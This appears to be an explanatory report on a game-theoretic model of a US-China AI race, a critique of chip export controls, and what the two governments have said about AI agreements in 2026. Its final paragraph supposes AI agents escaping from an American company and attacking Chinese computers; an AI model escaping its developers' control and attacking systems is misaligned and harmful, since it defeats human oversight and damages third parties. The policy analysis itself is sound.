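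| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Verification would help most in the Trust range, where both states want to pause and fail to do so only because they doubt each other. This range is widest for closely matched rivals. States can also reach Safe Harmony with less fear of catastrophe if winning matters less. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, evenly matched states would reach it at 5.9 instead of 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty would lower the threshold to 2.2, because neither state could count on winning by racing.

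Sinha uses the model to criticise Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. The essay assumes that China will not stop and proposes tighter controls on China's chip supply, which Sinha calls a plan for Subversion. He argues from the model that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that having fewer chips would not end it.

The equations support him on whether the laggard races, since a wider gap slightly raises the level of fear at which it would pause. But fewer chips make the laggard less likely to win. Doubling the gap in the last row cuts its chance of beating a paused leader from 38% to 8%, and the overall risk of losing control from about 6% to 1%. Export controls could therefore reduce the danger without changing China's choice.

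The model leaves out inspections, later rounds and penalties, and assumes that both governments fear catastrophe equally. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert warnings and new safety institutes as evidence that fear is growing, but public concern does not show how a president would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Sinha quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", a belief that favours racing in this model.

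### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on training it. What is publicly known about their 2026 meetings comes largely from what each side chose to say afterwards.

| Subject | Source of the claim |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | The United States announced both after a summit in September |
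| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump said after talks in Shenzhen in November that he and Xi Jinping agreed some were needed, but gave no details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks |
| Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on this |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke compares the two sides' accounts of the November meeting in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's claim is the most specific, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, in November 2024 the White House published an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

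According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's essay describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which he compares to Cold War limits on missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures the speed of self-improvement from outside.

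The incident channel is a smaller step but could be useful sooner. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning from the US government could keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate American attack. The channel would not reveal a secret training project, because a government running one would have no reason to report it.
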